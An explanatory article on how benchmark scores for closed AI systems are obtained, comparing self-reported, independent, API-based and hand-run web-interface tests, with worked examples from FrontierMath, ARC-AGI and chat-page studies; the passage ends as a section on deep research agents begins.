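# Self-reported and hand-run benchmark scores for closed AI systems

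## What kinds of scores exist for a closed AI system?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. People use benchmarks to measure what an AI system can do and to compare it with others. The score is usually a single number, often the percentage of questions the system got right. Developers publish scores when they release a product, customers check them before buying, and researchers compare them in tables.

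A closed AI system is one whose developer keeps the trained network on its own computers and lets other people use it but not download it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all closed. Any score measured by outsiders therefore depends on the access the company allows. Outsiders can use a program to send questions to many closed systems. Some systems are available only through a web page, so testers have to enter the questions by hand, as they did for Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Others are never released, so the only scores are the company's own. A comparison table can list all these kinds of scores side by side in the same format.

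### From a question to a score

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Which of these four compounds boils at the lowest temperature?", with options A to D, and the correct answer is C. A harness, the software that runs the test, adds instructions to the question, such as that the reply must end with "Answer:" and a letter. It sends the text to the model, finds the letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. A match earns one point and anything else earns none. The score is the average over all the questions.

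A model can give different answers to the same question, so careful testers ask more than once. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, tests most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls each attempt a trial, the full record of an attempt a transcript, and the part of the test that awards points a grader.

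A grader can be a few lines of code, another AI model or a person. Code is cheap to run and gives consistent results, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no points for a reply without the prescribed "Answer:" line, so a model that formats its replies badly can score below the 25 percent expected from guessing. An AI grader can grade free text, but its results may vary from run to run, and someone has to check a sample of them against human judgement. Human experts are the standard for grading quality, but they are slow and expensive.

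Many newer benchmarks consist of long tasks, such as repairing a program or finding an obscure fact on the web. For these, the harness also gives the model its tools and keeps track of earlier steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a harness that preserves progress and retries failed actions. A model may finish a task with this harness that it never completes with a simpler one, so its score depends on both the model and the harness.

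Testers also have to decide how many attempts count. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. In best-of-n, the system produces n answers and a selection step picks one to be graded. In majority voting, the system produces several answers and submits the most common one. A looser measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right.

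Depending on this choice, a table could list the same model at 60, 65 or 94 percent. Suppose the imaginary model has a 60 percent chance of picking C on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its pass@1 is then 60 percent. With three attempts, the chance that at least two answers are C is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 percent, which is roughly its score under majority voting. The chance that at least one answer is C is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. This is the model's pass@3. It is also the highest score possible with best-of-3, reached only if the selection step chooses a correct answer whenever there is one.

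The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers state how they combined repeated attempts. Google DeepMind's 2025 notes on Gemini 2.5 Pro used two labels for this. "Single attempt" meant no voting or parallel answers, while "multiple attempts" meant the system could choose among candidate answers.

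### The model and the product around it

The model is the trained network, and the system is the product people use. The system consists of the model, the hidden instructions, tools and filters the developer has put around it, and the routing software that decides which version of the model handles a request. An application programming interface (API) lets a script send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The web interface is the chat page or app where people use the finished product. The API and the web interface are both access routes, meaning ways for a tester to reach the system.

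Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, list what can affect the answer to a question asked on a chat page or through an API. On the chat page, the developer places its own instructions ahead of the user's words, sets the amount of reasoning and the randomness of the replies, and may let the product search the web unasked. The answer also depends on the user's subscription level, saved preferences and possibly membership of a trial group that receives a different variant. On the API, the programmer writes the instructions, can adjust some of the settings, and gets tools only on request.

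The API does not expose the bare network either, because the company still runs the machines and can change the answers, for example by storing the network's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Companies also generally don't reveal which exact version of a model produced a given reply on the chat page, so Wang and colleagues could only pair each chat product with the API model that seemed closest to it.

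One product name can cover more than one system to be tested. In the notes to *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 model announcement, OpenAI warns that the ChatGPT its customers use may give slightly different output from its test set-up, because the hidden instructions and tools differ. It adds in a footnote that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is slightly different in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode from the version in the API.

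### One question by three routes

When an outsider's script sends the boiling-point question to the model through the API, the outsider writes the standing instructions that precede the question, or leaves them empty, as Epoch AI does. The outsider also decides whether the model may use tools, chooses a reasoning effort (how much working the model does before it answers) from the available settings, sets the number of attempts and grades the replies. The developer still controls the network, the machines and any safety filters.

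A script can record the model's identifier, the settings, the exact prompts and responses, the time and the points awarded with little effort. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to also keep the version of the test code and, where a model did the grading, the grader's transcripts. With these records, another tester can repeat the run for as long as the company offers the same version of the model. Some identifiers specify that version more precisely than others. Among those in the study by Wang and colleagues, "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" includes a date, whereas "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" suggests a label that is reassigned with each update.

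In a hand-run test, a person opens the chat page, chooses a model from a menu, pastes in the question and copies the reply into a spreadsheet. The developer has written hidden instructions that the tester normally cannot read. Control over tools varies by product. Wang and colleagues could switch them off in ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini had no switch for web search, so they put a request not to search before each question. The tester can set reasoning effort only through a menu choice such as "Fast" or "Thinking". The tester decides how many times to ask each question but cannot control whether the product drafts several answers and shows only one.

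The tester grades the replies, either by eye or with the same program that an API test would use. The record consists of whatever the tester saved, such as the reply, the date, the subscription type, the model name shown in the menu, and perhaps a screenshot. If the tester forgot to note that web search was on, it may be impossible to find out later.

In an internal test, the developer makes all of these choices. It can run the model in a research environment that customers never see, with its own instructions, tools and harness. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports the model's highest scores at any reasoning effort, and for one programming benchmark the company added a message similar to part of the one in Codex, its coding product. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest effort setting in deployment, to reflect the vast majority of use, and capability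 tests at the highest, to find the upper limit.

In its methodology for the model Muse Spark, Meta reports that it gave the model two tools for a programming benchmark, averaged 15 attempts per problem, and corrected faulty tests in three problems. There is nothing improper about these choices, and the corrected tests are probably better. However, an outsider has to make the same choices to reproduce the score. The company may have complete transcripts, but it typically publishes only a score and a page or two of notes.

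### Who measured, and by which route

A self-reported score is one that the system's own developer measured and published, while an independent score is one that somebody else measured. These terms describe who measured the score, not how they accessed the system. A hand-run score is one that people obtained by entering the questions in the web interface and recording the answers, whether or not they work for the developer.

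Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) shows why the two properties need separate labels. Many of its Gemini scores are self-reported, but unless the notes indicate otherwise, the company obtained them through the Gemini API with a named model identifier and default settings for randomness, so an outsider could attempt much the same run. For one programming benchmark, however, the company used an internal version of its own harness, which an outsider would not have. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) is harder to classify because it does not specify how the company accessed Deep Think itself for most of the tests.

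| | Through the API | Through the web interface |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer measured** | Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3.5 Flash through the Gemini API | No certain example: Google DeepMind leaves the route for most Deep Think scores unstated |
| **Someone else measured** | Epoch AI tests models with its own prompts and settings | Wang and colleagues put benchmark questions to the chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |

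A company's staff could type questions into their own chat page, but they have faster ways to reach the model and little reason to do so. Wang and colleagues ran the outside test through the web interface with a program that operated the chat pages in a browser, rather than by hand. A score from a web interface may therefore come with logs as complete as the page allows, and readers can learn whether it does only from the tester's account of the method.

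An independent score can come from someone with a stake in the outcome. For its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI ran Anthropic's Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. Those count as independent scores for Claude, although a competitor produced them. A self-reported score, meanwhile, is still self-reported when another company copies it. The Gemini 3.5 Flash document takes its figures for rival models from the rivals' own reports, unless its notes name another source, such as a public leaderboard or Google's own run. The figures copied from rivals' reports are therefore self-reported scores, even in Google DeepMind's table.

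Provenance is the record of who measured a score, when, and by which access route. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) focus on who measured it in *Evaluation Cards*, a proposed format for publishing test results. The database they draw on has labels for the developer, an outside party and a collaboration between the two. They check separately for the settings needed for a rerun, such as the randomness of the replies and their maximum length. For a closed system, the record should also include the access route, because it determines which of those settings the tester could choose.

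Suppose a table gives one system 81 percent and another 78. The first system's developer obtained the 81 with its own harness at the highest reasoning effort. Someone with an ordinary subscription obtained the 78 by pasting the questions into a chat page. The three-point gap may reflect a better model, but it may also come from the harness, the hidden instructions, a rule allowing more attempts, or chance. What a reader can infer from the gap depends on whether it is larger than the difference the testing method alone could produce.

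## Why are some closed systems tested by hand, and which tests does that rule out?

Testers normally use the API, because a script can work through thousands of questions overnight. They use the web interface when the developer offers no API for a system, or when they want to measure the chat product itself. Cost, rules on stored data and the withdrawal of a model can also hinder API tests, but switching to the web interface rarely solves these problems. They tend to leave a missing cell, meaning that the system has no score in that part of a comparison table.

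### Systems and products without an API

In autumn 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI offered their most powerful settings (GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy) only in their own apps, without an API. For *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's staff therefore tested all three in the web apps on 48 research-level mathematics problems and graded the answers themselves. By the time they published the results, OpenAI had opened an API for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI had tested it again on the problems with its usual harness.

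Grok 4 Heavy had already been hard to test earlier that year, when xAI paid Epoch AI to assess its new models. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, the system runs several agents on a task in parallel and then compares their outputs. Its web version searched so readily that it often found published solutions to problems the evaluator wanted it to solve unaided. xAI suggested approximating the system by asking the standard Grok 4 several times through the API and looking at the best answer. That can overstate Grok 4 Heavy's performance, because a person who knows the solution picks the best attempt, whereas Grok 4 Heavy has to choose for itself.

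MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics contests, could run only the standard Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But xAI's most notable claim was that a different version, Grok 4 Heavy, scored 62 percent on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and xAI had graded those proofs itself.

By late 2026, scripts could query the leading developers' main models. For example, ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, tests commercial models through their APIs on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that people can solve without training. Its *Results* has November 2026 entries for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. However, the finished chat products still have no exact API equivalent.

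This matters when the product itself is being tested. A deep research agent, for example, searches the web in many steps and writes an answer or a report. Its score depends on how it plans its searches, which pages it opens and when it stops. A tester who sends the same question to the underlying model with a different search tool is testing a different system. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues tested ordinary chat through chat pages in spring 2026, although the closest models were all available by API.

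### Cost, message limits and terms of use

Testers pay for every question they send through an API, and long tasks can be very expensive. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* caps spending at $10,000 a run. In the first half of 2026, the foundation tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the 55 hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, its newest test. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a cost of more than $10,000, or over $180 a game, and a score of 1.5 percent. ARC Prize also changed its instructions to models at that time, but it did not retest the six models it had already run because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Scores from before and after the change therefore come from different prompts.

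Cost alone can also keep a system off ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

People who use a system through its web page pay for a subscription instead of a usage bill, but the developer limits how many messages they can send and may block activity that looks automated. Wang and colleagues opened eleven paid accounts. Their program sent at most 150 queries in any three-hour window and paused for two hours whenever it hit a limit, partly to respect the companies' limits and partly to avoid triggering bot detection.

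Terms of use are also a legal obstacle to automated testing. OpenAI's 2025 terms barred users from extracting output automatically, and Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms barred access by bot or script except with an API key or the company's permission. A tester who automates a chat page without permission risks losing the account partway through a run. Entering the questions by hand avoids that risk but is far slower.

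### Private questions and stored data

If a benchmark's answers are public, they may be in a model's training data, so *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on unpublished tasks. But testing a model through a company's API sends those tasks to the company's machines. ARC Prize therefore requires zero data retention, an agreement that the company will not keep the prompts or replies. It still expects some leakage over time, so it calls these tasks "semi-private" and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

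On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a rule that made such an agreement impossible. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers the model, and a companion page adds that zero data retention is not available in workspaces with access to it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests but said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Other testers also withheld private questions.

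ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, with a dash for ARC-AGI-3. The entry is dated to the model's launch day, so readers can't tell when the tests took place. Anthropic probably exempted ARC Prize from the 30-day retention rule before the tests, since it now lets some organisations use Fable models without retention.

The rule began to loosen publicly in September. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use the next model, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention until Anthropic finished a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. ARC Prize's entry for Fable 5.1 has no ARC-AGI-3 score either. The entry for Fable 5.2, from November, has all three ARC-AGI scores.

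Switching to the chat page would not have solved this problem. Anthropic notes that the new rule did not affect its consumer plans because it already retained what people typed there. Web search adds another risk on a chat page, since a search query can leak part of a secret question. ARC Prize keeps search off in its API tests for that reason.

### Timeouts, refusals and withdrawn models

Even with API access, testers may be unable to get a score. In December 2025, timeouts kept ARC Prize from verifying OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 at the model's highest reasoning setting. A model can work on one puzzle for so long that the connection closes before the answer arrives. ARC Prize says timeouts are more common at higher reasoning levels and promises to explain any level it leaves out.

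A dash is easier to interpret than a score from an incomplete run. When a model did not answer every task, ARC Prize marked the remaining tasks as incorrect, so a low score on the leaderboard may partly reflect a run that stopped early.

Sometimes the tester runs out of time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16 percent for that model on ARC-AGI-3 at the "High" effort setting but no score at "Max", because the testing window before the July release was short. A comparison of models at their highest settings would therefore lack a score for Opus 5, even though the model had an API and ARC Prize was willing to test it.

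Claude Fable 5 was also difficult to test because its safety filters screened each prompt before it reached the model. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, which the tester could count as a failure or replace with an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, measured 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. On the company's overall index, where few questions triggered the filters, the difference was about 0.2 points.

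Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Claude Code, the company's coding product, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Someone copying replies from a screen could easily miss such a switch.

Fable 5 became unavailable three days after launch. The US government had used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Access returned on 1 July. By then, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Anthropic had added filters that sent some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8. Cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 from June and July may therefore describe different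 systems.

Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but lacks some of the safeguards. It never had a public release, so most outsiders cannot test it at all. For models like this, the developer's own scores are often the main evidence.

### Why developers limit access

The heaviest settings probably reach the API late partly because they are expensive to run. Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents for every question, and a developer can limit demand for such a system by offering it only to subscribers, with a message limit. But API customers pay for what they use, so the developer could cover a high cost per question by charging them more. A shortage of computing power seems a likelier reason to delay an API.

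The developers have been more explicit about misuse. Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Anthropic therefore wants to keep prompts long enough to analyse them together. Willing adds that some of the misuse the company had seen came through stolen credentials of business customers, so knowing the customer was not enough protection.

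Developers also want to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists distillation among the uses that the model's safeguards target, along with dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Measures against distillation can also catch honest testers, because a benchmark run can look similar, with one account sending a long series of difficult questions and storing every reply.

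Testers object that these restrictions prevent them from checking companies' claims. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5 directly, and that any score with the filters on describes a system that can change, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time. The second point is hard to dispute, but the first is overstated. *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long computer tasks, did separate Fable 5's own answers from those that involved Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed without that help. However, the filters determined which tasks those were, so the figure is not a score for the full test.

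Epoch AI had a related complaint about xAI's olympiad result, which was that a company's own graders may be more generous with partial credit than outside graders. At the time, no company both published its grading guide in advance and released its models' solutions afterwards. Testers also depend on the developer's goodwill for early access, which Artificial Analysis received for Fable 5. Anthropic relaxed its retention rule after talking to more than 100 business customers, many of whom had struggled to use the models with sensitive data.

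### What a web page rules out

A tester who has only a chat page loses much of the control that a harness provides. The table lists each loss and a type of benchmark it makes impractical. A sandbox is an isolated computer on which a model can safely run commands, and tokens are the small pieces of text that companies count to measure and charge for use.

| What the tester loses | What becomes impractical | Example |
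|---|---|---|
| Large question sets | Broad exams of knowledge and reasoning | The 28,659 questions in six tests that Wang and colleagues shortened |
| Many repeated runs | Tests that select the best of many drafts | MathArena's olympiad test, with 32 drafts per solution |
| Fixed sampling settings | Studies of how scores change with randomness or reasoning effort | ARC Prize's charts of one model at several reasoning levels |
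| Tools switched off | Closed-book tests of recall or hand calculation | School mathematics contests |
| The tester's own harness or sandbox | Games, program repair and other long tasks | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Token and cost counts | Comparisons of efficiency | ARC Prize's chart of score against cost per task |
| Control over stored questions | Tests with secret questions | The semi-private ARC-AGI tasks |

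Some of these losses are only partial, because many chat pages give the tester a little control over tools or reasoning effort. Testers can also repeat queries by hand, but this quickly becomes unmanageable. In the MathArena test that Epoch AI describes, the model wrote 32 drafts of each solution and then picked one through a knockout of paired comparisons, which takes 31 comparisons. With six problems and four solutions to each, that makes 768 drafts and 744 comparisons, or about 1,500 queries.

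Contests meant for pencil and paper show most clearly why testers switch tools off. One problem from the AIME, a US school competition, is to count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short computer program can do this, but as of mid-2025 no model in MathArena's and Epoch AI's records had solved the problem without one. If a chat product runs code unasked, its answer is little evidence of the mathematical skill the contest was designed to test.

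Losing the harness matters most in long tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, a model makes a move in an unfamiliar game, sees the result and moves again, so a person testing it by hand would have to relay every step. The way the harness handles the model's memory between moves can also change the score a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI got 38.3 percent by keeping the reasoning and summarising older parts of the game. OpenAI's run used the public games rather than the hidden ones, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.

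ARC Prize responded that its standard set-up keeps the comparison fair. Its policy now provides for separate results from a minimal harness and from one with the developer's own memory features. A tester using a chat page could run neither version, because the chat product manages long conversations in its own way.

FrontierMath Tier 4 avoided most of these problems. It has few questions, and a tester can paste each one in as a single message. Epoch AI allows web search because the problems are not public and mathematicians look up papers too. The main difficulty was keeping the questions secret. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, already had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Entering those 20 in the web apps exposed the questions, but not the solutions, to the companies that run them.

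### How long a hand run takes

Wang and colleagues set their program a pace of 150 queries per three hours, or 72 seconds per query, which gives a rough lower limit for the labour of testing by hand. In that time, a person could enter a question, wait for the reply and save it with a fast model, but not with one that reasons for a long time, so the last column of the table assumes ten minutes per query. Both columns assume five runs of each question, one chat at a time and a 40-hour working week.

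| Questions | Queries in five runs | At 150 per three hours | At ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 5 hours | 42 hours, about one week |
| 858 | 4,290 | 86 hours, about two weeks | 715 hours, about 18 weeks |
| 28,659 | 143,295 | 2,866 hours, about 72 weeks | 23,883 hours, about 11 and a half years |

Several people with separate accounts could finish sooner, but the total amount of typing and copying would be the same. One person could also shorten the waiting time in the last column by keeping several slow chats open at once, as far as the message limit allows. The figures exclude grading and the pauses after the tester reaches a limit.

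The middle row gives the size to which Wang and colleagues reduced their six general tests using Metabench, a selection of the questions that best predict a model's score on the full set. They also sampled 200 prompts from each of three further tests. Even so, five runs on seven chat systems came to about 51,000 replies, which their program took eleven weeks to collect. The samples were large enough to compare the chat page with the API on the same questions, but the researchers did not try to estimate scores on the full tests.

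## How is a benchmark run by hand through a web page?

In October 2025, four evaluators gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 350 mathematics problems through the Gemini app. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes the procedure, including where the evaluators had to make decisions and how some of those decisions affected the score. Google commissioned the work, and Epoch AI kept editorial control.

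The problems make up FrontierMath, a benchmark that ranges from advanced undergraduate exercises to research questions. Each problem has a short final answer, usually a whole number or an exact expression. Tiers 1–3 contain 300 problems, and Tier 4 has the 50 hardest. The evaluators entered all 350 but left the 12 published samples out of the results. Deep Think solved 29 percent of the remaining 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 10 percent of the remaining 48 (5 problems) in Tier 4, both records at the time.

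These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose on the new version while the ranking of models stayed similar, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. The 2025 scores were therefore probably too low, whichever access route the testers used, because a mistake in a problem or its answer key usually causes a right answer to be marked wrong.

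### One message per problem

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the benchmark's usual API harness, in which a model can write a Python program, read the output and try again before it submits an answer through a separate tool. The evaluators sent Deep Think each problem in a single message and graded its single reply. They could have imitated the harness by running Deep Think's programs themselves and pasting the output back into the chat, but they decided against it because Deep Think could already run code inside the app.

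They still used the answer format of the usual harness. They asked Deep Think to explain its reasoning and then finish with a few lines of Python code that return the answer when run, so the existing grading program could check most of the replies. Code is also convenient for exact expressions, because a program can work out that √8 and 2√2 are equal. The message specified the type of answer the code had to return, such as a whole number, and a time limit of 30 seconds for running it.

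Asking for code might have made Deep Think worse at the mathematics, so the evaluators first tested the request on public problems from Tiers 1–3. Deep Think did as well with the request as with the problem alone. Using public problems was sensible because it kept the evaluators from tuning the wording to the problems that would count. But Tiers 1–3 had only ten public problems, which is too few to rule out a loss of several points.

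The wording of a prompt can change a score a lot. Epoch AI notes that in MathArena's test on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the standard Grok 4 scored 12 percent at first and 21 percent with a short prompt that xAI had used in training. This case is extreme because the olympiad requires proofs and Grok 4 had often given only a final answer.

### Screenshots and retries

For every problem, the evaluator saved the full reply, copied the snippet into its own file and took a screenshot showing the app in "Deep Think" mode. A second evaluator checked the screenshots. Otherwise, someone could forget to select the mode and record answers from a weaker Gemini model. The screenshot is good evidence of the menu setting, but it can't show which version of the model ran on Google's machines.

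The evaluators also set Gemini not to store their conversations or use them for training. Outside evaluators can do little more to keep problems secret when they test through a chat page, and the setting only helps if the company honours it.

Deep Think sometimes produced no response. The evaluator then tried again, up to ten times, and kept the first response, whether or not it was correct. Retrying after wrong answers would have turned the result into a form of pass@k.

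Nine of the 350 problems never got a response. If Deep Think had solved them at its usual rate, it would have gained two or three correct answers, or less than one percentage point. The effect could be smaller if the unanswered problems were long and difficult.

Testing through the API might not have avoided this. When Epoch AI ran an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro through the API on Tiers 1–3, 21 of the 290 problems (7 percent) still failed after at least ten retries, and Epoch marked them as incorrect. The share for Deep Think in the app was under 3 percent. In July 2025, API errors affected 8 of 48 Tier 4 problems for Grok 4. Because time was short, those problems were graded without a retry and generally counted as wrong.

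### Right answers in the wrong format

Nineteen of Deep Think's replies did not follow the instructions for the Python snippet. The evaluators checked these by hand and found the right answer in nine of them.

| Problem with the reply | Replies | With the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No Python snippet | 10 | 4 |
| Two nearly identical snippets, which did not copy out of the app as valid code | 6 | 2 |
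| Wrong type of answer, such as an expression instead of a polynomial | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong name for the function | 1 | 1 |

Epoch AI marked all nine as correct. This raised Deep Think's score by 3 percentage points on Tiers 1–3 (eight answers) and 2 points on Tier 4 (one answer). Under strict grading, it would have scored about 26 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 8 percent on Tier 4.

The argument for accepting these answers is that the format existed only for the graders' convenience. Someone reading the chat would have seen that Deep Think had solved the problem. The doubled snippets came partly from copying text out of the app, which has nothing to do with mathematics. If the aim is to find out which problems Deep Think can solve, accepting them seems right.

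This leniency is less clearly right when Deep Think is compared with models tested through the API, because Epoch AI's automatic grading can be strict about format, as it is on GPQA Diamond. On FrontierMath, models in the usual harness have a dedicated tool for submitting answers and can test their code first, so they probably make fewer formatting mistakes, but any they make may not get the same second look. The advantage to Deep Think is at most 3 points. Epoch AI published the counts, so anyone who prefers strict grading can subtract them.

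Rechecking malformed replies can raise the score but never lower it. To be even-handed, a grader would also have to check for right answers that Deep Think reached by bad reasoning, which do occur. In a separate test, the evaluators asked Deep Think ten times to solve a 2024 olympiad problem about a snail crossing a board of hidden monsters. It gave the correct number, 3, in four of the attempts, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. Deep Think would have scored 40 percent on that problem if only final answers were graded, and zero if proofs were graded. FrontierMath's problems are meant to resist guessing, and any lucky answers would also raise the scores of API models.

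### GPT-5 Pro in the app and through the API

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on the 48 private Tier 4 problems twice, first by hand in the web app and then through the API with the usual harness. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in total, so it solved only four both times (6 + 6 − 8 = 4). It solved two more only in the web app and two only through the API, and it didn't solve the other 40 in either run.

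| | Solved through the API | Missed through the API | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved in the web app** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Missed in the web app** | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| **Total** | 6 | 42 | 48 |

The test–retest agreement, meaning the share of problems that were both right or both wrong, is 44 of 48, or 92 percent. It is high mainly because GPT-5 Pro missed 40 of the problems twice. Of the eight problems it solved at least once, it solved only four in both runs.

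Five of these eight problems were among the 20 that Epoch AI held back from OpenAI, so prior access is unlikely to explain the score.

The equal totals are evidence against a very large gap between the app and the API, but they don't show that the two perform equally well. The two runs disagreed on four problems, which gives the difference between the scores a standard error of √4 ÷ 48, or about 4 percentage points. A rough 95 percent interval extends twice that far on each side, so the app could be up to about 8 points better or worse than the API, which is a substantial difference for a model that scores 13 percent.

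The two runs also differed in more than how the model was accessed. In the app, GPT-5 Pro had a simple prompt and could search the web and run code. The API harness gave it a Python tool but no web search, and limited it to 100,000 tokens per problem, which Epoch AI raised tenfold the following month. The totals may have matched only because web search helped in the app while something else, such as OpenAI's hidden instructions, lowered the score by a similar amount.

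We also can't conclude that the route caused the runs to disagree on four problems, because GPT-5 Pro might have changed its answers just as often in two runs through the same API. To test whether the route matters, a tester would need several runs by each route, with the same tools and far more questions, as in the comparison of chat pages and APIs by Wang, Baumann and colleagues.

The count of six changed in January 2026, when Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem and gave GPT-5 Pro credit for that problem.

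### Why a one-problem lead means nothing

GPT-5 Pro set a new record on Tier 4 with six correct answers, one more than Deep Think. Epoch AI noted that the lead was not statistically significant.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which underlying success rates are compatible with an observed score. It works better than the simplest textbook formula when there are few questions or the score is close to 0 or 100 percent. If p is the observed score, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, the limits are:

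(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 6 of 48, p is 0.125. The term z²/2n is 0.040, the square root is 0.052, and the divisor is 1.08. The limits are therefore (0.165 ± 0.102) ÷ 1.08, or about 6 percent and 25 percent. The same calculation for Deep Think's 5 of 48 gives almost the same range, about 5 percent to 22 percent.

Because both systems faced the same problems, a more sensitive comparison can count only the problems that one system solved and the other missed. If the systems were equally good, each such problem would be like a coin toss. The smallest result that would be significant at the usual 5 percent level is six wins to none, since the chance of six tosses all falling the same way is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3 percent. GPT-5 Pro solved one more problem than Deep Think, so the split could be anything from one win to none, if it solved all of Deep Think's problems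 and one more, to six wins to five, if they had no solved problems in common. None of these splits is close to significant.

Ordinary choices in the test can also change the scores by as much as the lead. Strict grading would have taken one Tier 4 answer away from Deep Think and doubled the lead. When GPT-5 Pro was run again, it solved two problems it had missed before and failed two it had solved.

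Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later hand run in which GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, nine more than GPT-5 Pro. The evaluators used the ChatGPT website because the API kept timing out. The score's Wilson interval, about 20 to 45 percent, overlaps slightly with GPT-5 Pro's, but two equally good systems would seldom end up nine problems apart, so GPT-5.2 Pro was very probably better at this test. The announcement labelled the score as a manual run, and the evaluators found faults in two of the problems while running it.

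### When the product searches for the answer

Web search causes more trouble when a test's problems are public. Epoch AI's 2025 assessment of Grok 4 Heavy used problems from well-known contests and from the evaluator's personal blog, and the model's web version tended to find published solutions. A correct answer could therefore reflect search skill rather than mathematical ability. The evaluator did not think this seriously hampered his work, partly because he could also test the standard Grok 4 through the API.

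On the private Tier 4 problems, the same habit was legitimate, and Grok 4 Heavy lagged behind both GPT-5 Pro and Deep Think.

A tester may not know whether a product has searched the web. One of the olympiad problems that the evaluators gave to Deep Think uses the word "aquaesulian", which the problem's writers coined for the 2024 contest in Bath. A search for the word would have turned up the problem and its solution. Deep Think failed all ten times, so Epoch AI inferred that it had probably not searched. That inference is reasonable, but if Deep Think had given a correct proof, it would have been much harder to tell whether it had looked it up.

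### Collecting reports from research products

A deep research agent is built to search, and it answers with a long report instead of a number. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how researchers collect these reports from product pages.

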